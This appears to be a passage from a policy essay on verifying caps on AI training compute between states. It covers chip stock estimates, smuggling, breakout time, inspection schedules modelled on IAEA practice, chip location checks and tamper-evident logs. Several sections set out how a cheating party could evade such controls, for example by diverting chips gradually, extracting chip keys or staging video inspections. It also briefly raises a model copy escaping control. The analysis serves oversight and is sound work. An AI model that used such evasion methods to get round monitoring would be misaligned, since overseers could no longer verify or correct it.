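This gave them about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs. A mistake at any step would carry through to the total. Epoch AI says four out of five of its power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger errors. When its analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

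An attacker could tolerate this uncertainty, because Horinger would be an important target in the same location whether it held 36,000 H100-equivalents or 141,000. But the uncertainty is far too large for someone trying to confirm a cap from outside, even if they know exactly where the data center is. The range spans 105,000 H100-equivalents, about 13 times the uncounted stock that could complete a forbidden run in a year. Inspectors inside the building could remove most of that uncertainty by counting the chips.

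### Estimating the whole stock

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a country has made or obtained. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI based the 2026 figure on how much memory Huawei could obtain for each type of chip, and the figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of the company's plans. Still, a 1% error in the 2026 estimate would be 8,800 H100-equivalents, more than the 7,900 in the example.

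Smuggled chips are far harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range wider than the imaginary rival's whole stock.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. In one case, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by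 the number of chips each might sell. The two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling leaves a public trace. In the first method, the share detected might be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Earlier estimates also fall within Epoch AI's range. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, starting from CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of its second method from the same CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent counts would be.

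Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, though, and many probably sit in ordinary commercial data centers whose owners are hiding them only from the United States. China could probably locate a large share of them if it joined a treaty and wanted to comply. But if it wanted to cheat, these might be the first chips it left out of its declaration, since foreign inspectors would have no reliable sales record to check the declaration against.

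The gap extends beyond China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could trace another 1.1 million to China but not to a particular company. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

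All these estimates come from small groups that work mostly with public information, so the error ranges reflect what a well-informed outsider can learn today. Governments have better satellites, intercepted messages and customs files, and a treaty would add company records and site visits. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and domestic police forces search together for unregistered chips. Inspectors with access could do much better than outsiders, but reaching the completeness in the example would require an enormous improvement on these estimates.

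### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

The most optimistic published figures come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The forecasting group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They would find most of these in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of the plan that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

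A search that found 98.5% of the imaginary rival's chips would miss 15,000. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months, so even this optimistic search would not secure the cap. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a global stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so missing 1.5% worldwide would leave 330,000 unfound. A single country is unlikely to control all of them, but 15,000 would be enough to complete the same run in the same time.

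Plan A can work despite this because it does not rely on stopping every secret run. Its open projects would continue under inspection, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. This reasonably answers the fear that a cheater will win a decisive lead. It is less reassuring if a small project could do great harm without leading, and it would not help much under a treaty such as MIRI's, which is supposed to stop everyone from advancing.

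These estimates concern the size of a covert project. How long it could stay hidden depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person involved has a 0.1% chance each year of exposing it, through conscience, carelessness or a foreign recruiter. The chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is:

1 − 0.999^(people × *t*)

With 300 people, the project has a 26% chance of exposure in the first year and an even chance within about 2.3 years. With 30 people, an even chance takes about 23 years. The 0.1% is an invented number, and people in the same project do not leak independently of one another. But the calculation suggests that a low cap is hard to enforce for two reasons. Fewer chips are enough to break it, and fewer chips need fewer people, who can keep the secret for longer.

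Baker found that none of the nuclear programs early inspectors missed produced a weapon. That is mildly encouraging, but a nuclear program takes many years and a good deal of distinctive equipment. In the example, 7,900 chips would finish their work in one year, before the 300-person project had reached a 50% chance of being exposed.

### Why a registry is better than a search

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that a well-funded developer could train a large model across many small, widely separated sites, though less efficiently than in one big data center. A search for buildings relies on the large amounts of land, electricity and cooling that a big site needs. Dividing the chips among many modest buildings makes those signs fade or disappear, but the developer still needs at least as many chips. A registry that tracks every chip from the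 factory would show that they were missing, wherever they had gone.

This strengthens Scher and Thiergart's case for registries. They thought a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it could get them. They also thought a search for buildings would be needlessly intrusive, since some data centers run classified government networks. They counted fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips, which would be easier to watch than thousands of data centers.

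Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a registry tracks every new chip into a monitored facility, inspectors need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the unregistered stock cannot grow, and it gradually shrinks as old chips break. But they expect this initial search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit falls, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are so many of them. Better algorithms would also let the surviving chips do more each year.

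Registries therefore work well for future chips but poorly for those already scattered, including smuggled ones. Inspectors would still need to search for the buildings that hold these chips. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of other specialized data center parts where they have delivered equipment, then using satellite images and news reports to choose suspicious sites to inspect. Scher and Thiergart also want to track chips and search for buildings, with more weight on the chips.

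A chip count is much less useful for strike-readiness than for confirming a compute cap. If 7,900 registered chips disappear, an inspector can demand an explanation, but an attacker still doesn't know where to strike. Splitting a project over many sites makes the attacker's task harder, because it has to find and hit more places, and the rival can carry on with whatever survives.

### Iran's missing uranium

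By June 2025 the locations of Iran's main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, were publicly known, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had visited them regularly. When Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, the agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. By the agency's usual measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On June 22 the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

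The strikes severely damaged the buildings, but inspectors could no longer account for the uranium. Satellite images had shown trucks outside Fordow a few days before the American attack, but not whether they carried anything. Iran had also announced a new enrichment site the day before the war, and inspectors had not yet seen it. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later allowed some visits to undamaged facilities but kept inspectors away from the bombed ones.

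By November 2025 the IAEA had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer connect its last count of Iran's uranium to what Iran might still have. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, thought most of the uranium was still at the damaged sites, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In late February 2026, just before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, the agency still could not verify how much uranium there was or where it was. More bombing might bury the material deeper, but inspectors would have to reach the containers to count them.

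The Americans and Israelis knew enough to strike, since they could find the plants and wreck them. But about a tenth of the uranium would be enough for one bomb, so an inspector would have needed to account for more than 90% of it to rule one out. Before the war, the IAEA had a good count of the declared stock. The attack on the known buildings made that count out of date and gave Iran a new reason to hide what remained.

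An attack on data centers could have the same effect on a count of AI chips. Surviving chips would be fairly easy to move, since 7,900 H100s fit in about 1,000 servers. But they would be harder to hide than uranium while in use, because running that many takes several megawatts of power and enough cooling to remove the heat, whereas a container of uranium can sit in a tunnel for years.

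## How quickly must the information arrive?

Information about a rival's AI work is useful only while there is still time to act on it. That depends on three lengths of time. Warning time is how far in advance a state learns of the feared event. The refresh interval is the time between the state's looks at its rival. Response time is how long the state takes, after an alarm, to confirm the finding and respond effectively. A government with excellent satellites can still act too late if its ministers need six weeks to agree.

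Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, connect these through breakout time, the time from the first breach of a limit to the completion of what the limit was meant to prevent. They argue that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each state can detect and respond to dangerous AI development within the other's breakout time. In the worst case the breach begins just after the last look, so the condition is:

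refresh interval + response time < breakout time

An inspector confirming a compute cap has to meet the same condition.

### When an attack comes too late

A state that relies on strike-readiness may have only until the end of a training run to strike. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a run may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which a developer could send to another site in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An attacker who strikes after that has to find every small cluster that might hold a copy.

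Copies also exist before the run ends, so an attack halfway through may destroy the chips without destroying the progress. Suppose a developer is using 29,000 H100s for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An attack destroys all of them, but the developer has an up-to-date copy of the weights and 5,000 H100s elsewhere:

| Day of the attack | Share of the run left | Days to finish on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
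| 10 | 90% | 522 |
| 50 | 50% | 290 |
| 90 | 10% | 58 |
| 100 | None | 0 |

An attack on day 10 delays the developer by well over a year, while an attack on day 90 delays it by less than two months. The attacker's evidence probably improves over the same period, as spies learn more about the project. The longer a government waits to be sure, the less its attack will delay the developer.

The attacker also cannot easily demand that the rival delete a finished model. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, because a state that had honestly deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Even tamper-proof logs of the training run would not prove that every copy was gone, because a developer might extract the weights by measuring physical traces of a chip's activity, such as its power use. The developer has much better access to the chips than an outside thief would.

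A state that wants to prevent a rival's new model from existing must act before training ends. After that, an attack on large data centers could still limit how widely the rival uses the model, because running thousands of copies for AI research would take a great many chips. That might be enough for a state that fears being overtaken, but it would do little to reassure one that fears a single copy could escape control.

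### Slow signals and fast ones

A state has plenty of time to observe a data center under construction. Huawei's Horinger campus took about 20 months to go from cleared land to its first open AI building, so one satellite photograph a month would have given an observer about 20 chances to notice it. Cooling equipment and power supplies also take time to install.

Construction is a less reliable warning if the owner is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Construction also warns only of new capacity, so a country that already has large data centers can begin a project its rival fears in one of them without building anything.

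The change that matters may then be in software. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that training a harmful model requires the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data. An operator could stop serving customers and start thousands of automated researchers within minutes, and satellite images and electricity readings might not show the change.

More frequent photographs cannot solve this problem. To see the change soon after it happens, a state needs continuous access to something inside, such as the chips, the code or the staff's messages. Otherwise, it has to respond to the slow signals and treat any large enough data center as a threat, regardless of what it is doing, which is close to the earlier red line that Abecassis prefers.

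### How fast could automated research move?

Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about how long an intelligence recursion would take. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis reports that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take the claim to mean days to weeks. They reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think is plenty of time to disrupt it.

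Abecassis raises another objection, which holds even if the recursion takes longer than days. A state that waits until its rival has deployed automated researchers is reacting as late as it can. By then, very little may separate an acceptable use, such as writing software, from a decisive one, such as designing a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

Even if a rival's recursion takes months, a government may also have little time to respond, because it must first discover what is happening. Suppose the recursion takes six months, spies need two months to discover it and the government needs another month to confirm their report. That leaves about 13 weeks. Climbing four steps of the escalation ladder, with a three-week wait after each to see whether the rival backs down, would take 12 weeks. If the recursion takes three months, the same delays leave no time for even the first step.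 The gradual escalation that is supposed to keep MAIM stable therefore works only if the recursion is fairly slow.

Nobody has observed a complete recursion, so the best evidence is indirect. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that AI companies were racing to automate their own research. He also gives estimates of how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year, ranging from threefold, the figure used in MIRI's draft treaty, to sixtyfold.

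Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. These would be speedups of 10 and 120 times. Combining them with the two estimates gives the time it would take for the computation required to fall tenfold:

| Yearly reduction at today's pace | Today's pace | A decade of research in a year | A decade of research in a month |
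|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 weeks | 6 days |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |

The results range from two days to more than two years, so both sides of the dispute can find support in them. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree so much about the current rate of progress. A tenfold gain might also fall far short of superintelligence. The fastest cases assume that experiments speed up along with the ideas, but experiments need chips, which don't run faster when an AI designs the experiment. Barnett and Scher list how algorithmic progress depends on computing power among the questions researchers still need to answer.

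A government planning for strike-readiness thus has weak grounds for assuming it will have many months. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a fallback in case a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. The inspections they propose could help states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. This is sensible, but a state would need the inspections in place before the recursion began.

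### How often to inspect under a cap

A cap gives the inspector a definite quantity to work with. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, so breakout time is:

2.9 million ÷ number of diverted H100s

A party that diverts 10,000 chips needs about 290 days. With 100,000 it needs about 29.

Quarterly inspections work well against the smaller diversion, because even a party that starts the day after a visit will have finished less than a third of the run by the next one. With 100,000 chips, it could complete three forbidden runs between visits. Even monthly inspections would not reliably catch one of these runs in progress, since it could begin just after one visit and end just before the next.

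Finding the violation is also only the start. Suppose inspectors need 14 days to confirm what they have found and governments need another 30 to stop it. The largest diversion that they can stop before the run is complete is:

2.9 million ÷ (days between inspections + 44)

| Inspections | Longest time from breach to halt | Largest diversion stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 135 days | 21,000 H100s |
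| Monthly | 74 days | 39,000 H100s |
| Weekly | 51 days | 57,000 H100s |
| Daily | 45 days | 64,000 H100s |

Daily inspections still could not stop the run on 100,000 chips, because the response alone takes longer than the run. Speeding up the response helps more than inspecting more often. If confirming and stopping a violation took four days instead of 44, monthly inspections could stop a diversion of 85,000 H100s, and weekly inspections could stop one of 264,000.

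A cap makes a response that quick at least physically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once chips are gathered in a monitored facility, its operator can cut power to all of them from one place. They don't say what should trigger a response or who should decide on it. The council in MIRI's draft treaty, which is supposed to rule within hours or days, would be fast enough if governments obeyed it.

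These figures also assume fairly slow training, which favors the inspectors. If the party used 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, the run would take only 1.2 million chip-days, and quarterly inspections could stop a diversion of up to about 8,900 chips rather than 21,000. A stricter cap would leave even less time. Even at the slower speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, so scheduled inspections would be nearly useless.

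Surprise visits help somewhat, because a party that knows the date of the next quarterly visit can fit a 29-day run between two of them. If visits came at random, four times a year on average, the chance of at least one falling during the run would be about 27%. With an average of one a month, it would be about 62%. But a visit on the 28th day would catch the violator too late to prevent the model.

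Chips that keep records have a similar limitation. Under the plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, inspectors could find a forbidden run from the past few months in a chip's logs, so quarterly visits could detect even the 29-day run. However, the paper acknowledges that the owner could by then have copied the weights undetectably. Late discovery can still deter a party that fears punishment.

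To stop a fast run, inspectors need information between visits. Cameras and the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose could supply some of it. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart recommend would lengthen breakout time, because an owner would have to rewire the data center before training could begin, rather than just make a software change that an outsider would miss. Rewiring takes days or weeks of physical work, which cameras can record.

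### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

The IAEA has faced a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors must visit nuclear plants often enough to catch a state diverting nuclear material before it can make a bomb. The agency's method starts with a quantity of material and a length of time.

The quantity, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The time, called conversion time, is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb.

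The agency then set its goals for detection according to how near each material was to use in a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
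| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Used fuel gets a longer interval because it is intensely radioactive and a state would have to separate the useful material chemically. Low-enriched uranium also gets a longer interval because it needs further enrichment. The agency could also relax the goals for a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

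The goals were a compromise from the start. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described wide disagreement over how timely inspections needed to be and whether effort would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found it puzzling that the agency allowed a month to detect the loss of metal that, by its own estimate, a state could make into weapon parts in seven to ten days. That estimate seemed realistic to him because he calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

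Cochran also thought a month was too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff would hardly have time to report to its governing board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the parts were ready. Limited money and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The nuclear system therefore had trouble with all three lengths of time, even though the material it dealt with takes days or weeks to turn into a weapon.

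The IAEA has since moved toward plans designed for each state as a whole. Its 2022 glossary describes inspectors working out how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, then choosing the frequency and intensity of checks accordingly. The glossary keeps the same significant quantities and conversion times.

### Applying the method to chips

For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity would be 2.9 million chip-days, or fewer if inspectors assume the fastest plausible use. Inspectors could sort chips by how soon their owner could begin a forbidden run. Chips in a warehouse still need servers, power and cooling, so a check every few months might be enough. Chips linked by slow connections need only rewiring, which would justify more frequent checks and a camera. The owner of a fully connected cluster could start soonest, because it needs only new code.

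The nuclear method doesn't work well for that last case, because a chip can be switched from permitted to forbidden work at once, whereas plutonium must first be made into a weapon in a workshop. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a centrifuge plant that makes low-enriched uranium for power stations. Cochran quotes an estimate that such a plant could settle into a new pattern of production within hours. Its owner would still have to accumulate enough highly enriched uranium and make the weapon.

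A party can also misuse chips without moving them. If a state removes 8 kg of plutonium, the store is short by 8 kg until somebody puts it back. But if a party uses 100,000 chips for a secret run and returns them to ordinary work a month later, inspectors who then count the chips will find none missing. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips were used over time, as well as for the chips themselves.

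Diverted computing time is harder to detect when it is taken in small amounts. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. Cochran calculated that a large plant for separating plutonium from used fuel could lose a significant quantity in about a month without exceeding the normal error in its accounts. Compute accounting has the same weakness. The owner of a million H100s who diverted 5% of their working time would have the equivalent of 50,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 58 days. An inspector who knew the chips' utilization only to within a few percentage points might not notice.

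Physics keeps the nuclear quantities fairly stable. The agency listed 8 kg of plutonium in 2001 and again in 2022. Cochran thought the figure about eight times too high, but the amount needed for a bomb was not shrinking every year, as the computation needed for a given AI capability is. Even at the lowest rate that Barnett cites, a run on 10,000 chips that takes 290 days this year would take about 97 days next year and 32 the year after. Quarterly inspections that were frequent enough at first would soon be too slow unless the number of chips also fell.

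States could respond by lengthening breakout time. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped existing warships. This would give a state more time to notice a violation and respond, whether it relies on the threat of attack or on a cap. It would help much less once an AI system could do AI research by itself, since a small stock of chips might then be enough for a rapid advance. Barnett and Scher say that countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, and that verifying the deletion appears difficult.

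## Who holds the information, and who can be shown it?

A state preparing to strike a rival's AI project gathers most of its information through its own intelligence services, and it has to convince only its own leaders. A state confirming a compute cap depends on records kept by others, including chip makers, power companies and the government it is checking. It can show these records to other countries more easily than intelligence, but some of the record keepers have a reason to falsify them.

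### The holders

| Holder | Information | Why others may not get it or trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The observing state's intelligence services | Intercepted messages, detailed satellite images, agents' reports | Sharing it may reveal how they got it |
| Chip makers and server companies | How many chips they sold, and to whom | Buyers may use front companies or resell the chips |
| Cloud companies | Who rented chips, and for how long | Customers expect confidentiality |
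| Data center operators | Which chips are installed and what they ran | The operator may be the violator |
| Electricity suppliers | How much power a site draws | Meters can't separate AI from other computing |
| The inspected government | Chip registers, customs files, secret military clusters | It may want to hide a violation |
| Employees | What a project is really doing | They may fear punishment |

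Strike-readiness relies mainly on the first row and cap verification on the rest, although spies can also steal what the other holders know.

Several records are better than one only if different people control them. Suppose each record has a 10% chance of being false. If a chip maker, a data center operator and a power company each decide independently whether to lie, the chance that all three records are false is 0.1%. If one government can dictate all three, the chance is still 10%. Government control is a particular concern in China, where the state owns the main electricity grids and several large cloud providers. In the United States, private companies hold most of the records, so the government would need legal authority to share them. It could also classify the records of any company that worked on a secret project.

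Employees are harder to control, and Congress has considered paying them to come forward. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. An inspectorate could offer similar rewards, but it would be asking people to inform on their own government, which is much more dangerous than informing on a smuggler.

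### Evidence that a state must keep secret

A government that reads the messages of a rival's engineers may know more about their project than any inspector could learn. If it publishes one of those messages, the engineers will find a safer way to communicate. Intelligence services therefore hide their evidence from the target and often share only their conclusions with allies.

A state that plans to act alone loses little by keeping its information secret, since an attacker under MAIM doesn't have to prove anything to outsiders. Secrecy is a much bigger problem when a state wants allies to impose sanctions or a treaty council to rule against a violator. Baker and colleagues say one weakness of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify.

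In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Several members were unconvinced, and after the invasion US searchers found no stockpiles. One of Powell's main sources, an Iraqi defector, had invented his account, and nobody on the Council had been able to question him.

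Secret evidence persuaded more people ten years earlier, when inspectors could compare it with their own findings. The IAEA had analyzed samples from North Korea and concluded it had separated plutonium more often than it declared. The United States then supplied satellite images of two sites where North Korea might have hidden the waste. The agency showed the images to its governing board in a closed session in February 1993, and the board backed a demand for access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

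North Korea's refusal was itself evidence, and any country could see it without anyone having to reveal a secret source. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusing country was hiding something worse.

### Evidence that a party declares

An inspected party can show its declaration to anyone but can also falsify it. Inspectors therefore need to compare each declaration with information held by someone the party doesn't control.

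Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s. At about 1.2 kilowatts each, the rate implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, they should draw 12 megawatts. If the power company's bills show an average of 18 megawatts, the extra 6 could supply another 5,000 H100s or many ordinary servers. That gap would give inspectors a good reason to look inside, though it wouldn't prove a violation. Bills that match the declaration don't rule out undeclared chips, because a site with its own gas turbines can produce power that the supplier never measures.

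Supplier records have a similar weakness. They show what left the factory and who bought it, but not where the chips went after a resale. The records already exist, but chip makers and server companies would have to open them to inspectors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server company, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is true, the co-founder of a company whose records inspectors would request had a strong reason to falsify them.

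Sellers can make the records more useful by investigating buyers before each sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends software that searches corporate filings for a buyer's concealed owners. Exporters could adopt it within about a year. The software can stop a bad sale but cannot track the chips afterward.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 125 miles per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

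greatest possible distance = 125 miles × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 250 miles away. Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China, is more than 1,100 miles from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. However, much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia are also within 250 miles of Singapore, so one server can rule out China without showing which of the three countries the chip is in.

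Using several servers narrows the area. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which corresponds to about one millisecond of unexplained delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. Either is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing, so it could help to confirm a limit on chip holdings but would be almost no help in confirming a limit on training.

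Location verification requires the chip maker to add the feature and the owner to keep the chip connected. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, since its chips already have the hardware to communicate, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy. Avellar points out that chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to a challenge. Under a cap, inspectors would at least have a reason to ask about a registered chip that stopped responding, but an unregistered chip would never receive a challenge.

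A determined owner might also cheat by having another device answer. Anyone who extracts the secret key that identifies a chip could put the key in a computer in Singapore and run the chip somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. They have yet to show that it works on a large fleet whose owners are trying to fool it.

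CSET researchers concluded that signal delay is more cost-effective than physical inspection, and that the best system would probably combine the two, with few visits. They were considering smuggling, where catching a fair share of offenders may be enough. A compute cap can fail if inspectors cannot account for 1% of chips, so it would probably need more visits than CSET suggests.

### American law and Nvidia's software

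The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on American AI chips sent abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 and that a group of representatives introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Lawmakers were still considering it at the end of November.

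The bill is less strict than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Commerce could choose signal delay, but it could also accept on-site audits or company attestations. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips out beforehand.

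A more basic limitation for a compute cap is that the bill covers only chips that leave the United States. It would give foreign inspectors no information about the much larger number that stay.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements for these checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' questions about it. But Nvidia later decided to require a location tool, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

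That tool is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or say what would happen to a company that declined.

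The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends readings of power, temperature, utilization and errors to Nvidia. The program cannot change anything on the server, and anyone may examine its code. The service checks once a day that each chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The chip signs measurements, Nvidia compares them with the expected values, and the owner sees a pass or a fail. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older ones such as the H100. The tool estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

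An inspector checking a training limit would want the utilization readings, but they go to an American company, which China has little reason to trust with information about its data centers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia has said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, and PC Guide reports that it has had to deny this more than once. Under a treaty, both countries would want to examine the program and control where the readings went. China would also have to install something similar on Huawei's chips and persuade the Americans that it worked.

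Foster wants to go further with a bill that would require a license before an advanced GPU could run. Whoever controlled the licensing system could then switch off other people's computers as well as locate them. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

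### Logs, cameras and seals

An operator could keep a log of every job its chips run, and the inspectors' problem would be to make sure that it doesn't rewrite the log before they arrive. One solution is to link the entries with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data that changes completely if anyone alters the data:

code for today = hash of (today's entry + code for yesterday)

Each day the operator sends inspectors only the code, which is typically 32 bytes long and doesn't disclose the entry. If the operator later alters an entry, every code from that entry's day onward will change and no longer match the inspectors' copies. Inspectors can demand to see a few entries chosen at random and check that each matches its code, while the operator keeps the rest secret.

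This makes a log hard to revise, but an operator could still write a false entry in the first place or leave out a job. Linked codes are cheap and widely used in software, but trustworthy entries require secure chips or monitoring devices that engineers haven't finished developing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a non-specialist, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause on training agreed today would mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until those tools were ready.

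Cameras and seals are much closer to ready, because nuclear inspectors have used them for decades. A seal is a tag or loop of fiber that breaks if anyone opens the door or cabinet it secures. Together, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved chips or rewired a server hall since the last visit, without exposing code or data, but they can't show what the chips computed. The operator has to let inspectors install them and must not remove or tamper with them. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras during a dispute. The agency could no longer see what was happening, but it was obvious that something had changed.

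Avellar considers video tours a cheaper substitute for site visits but warns that owners could stage them or fake the pictures with AI. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by using its own cameras, in sealed housings, that sign each image as they take it.

### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

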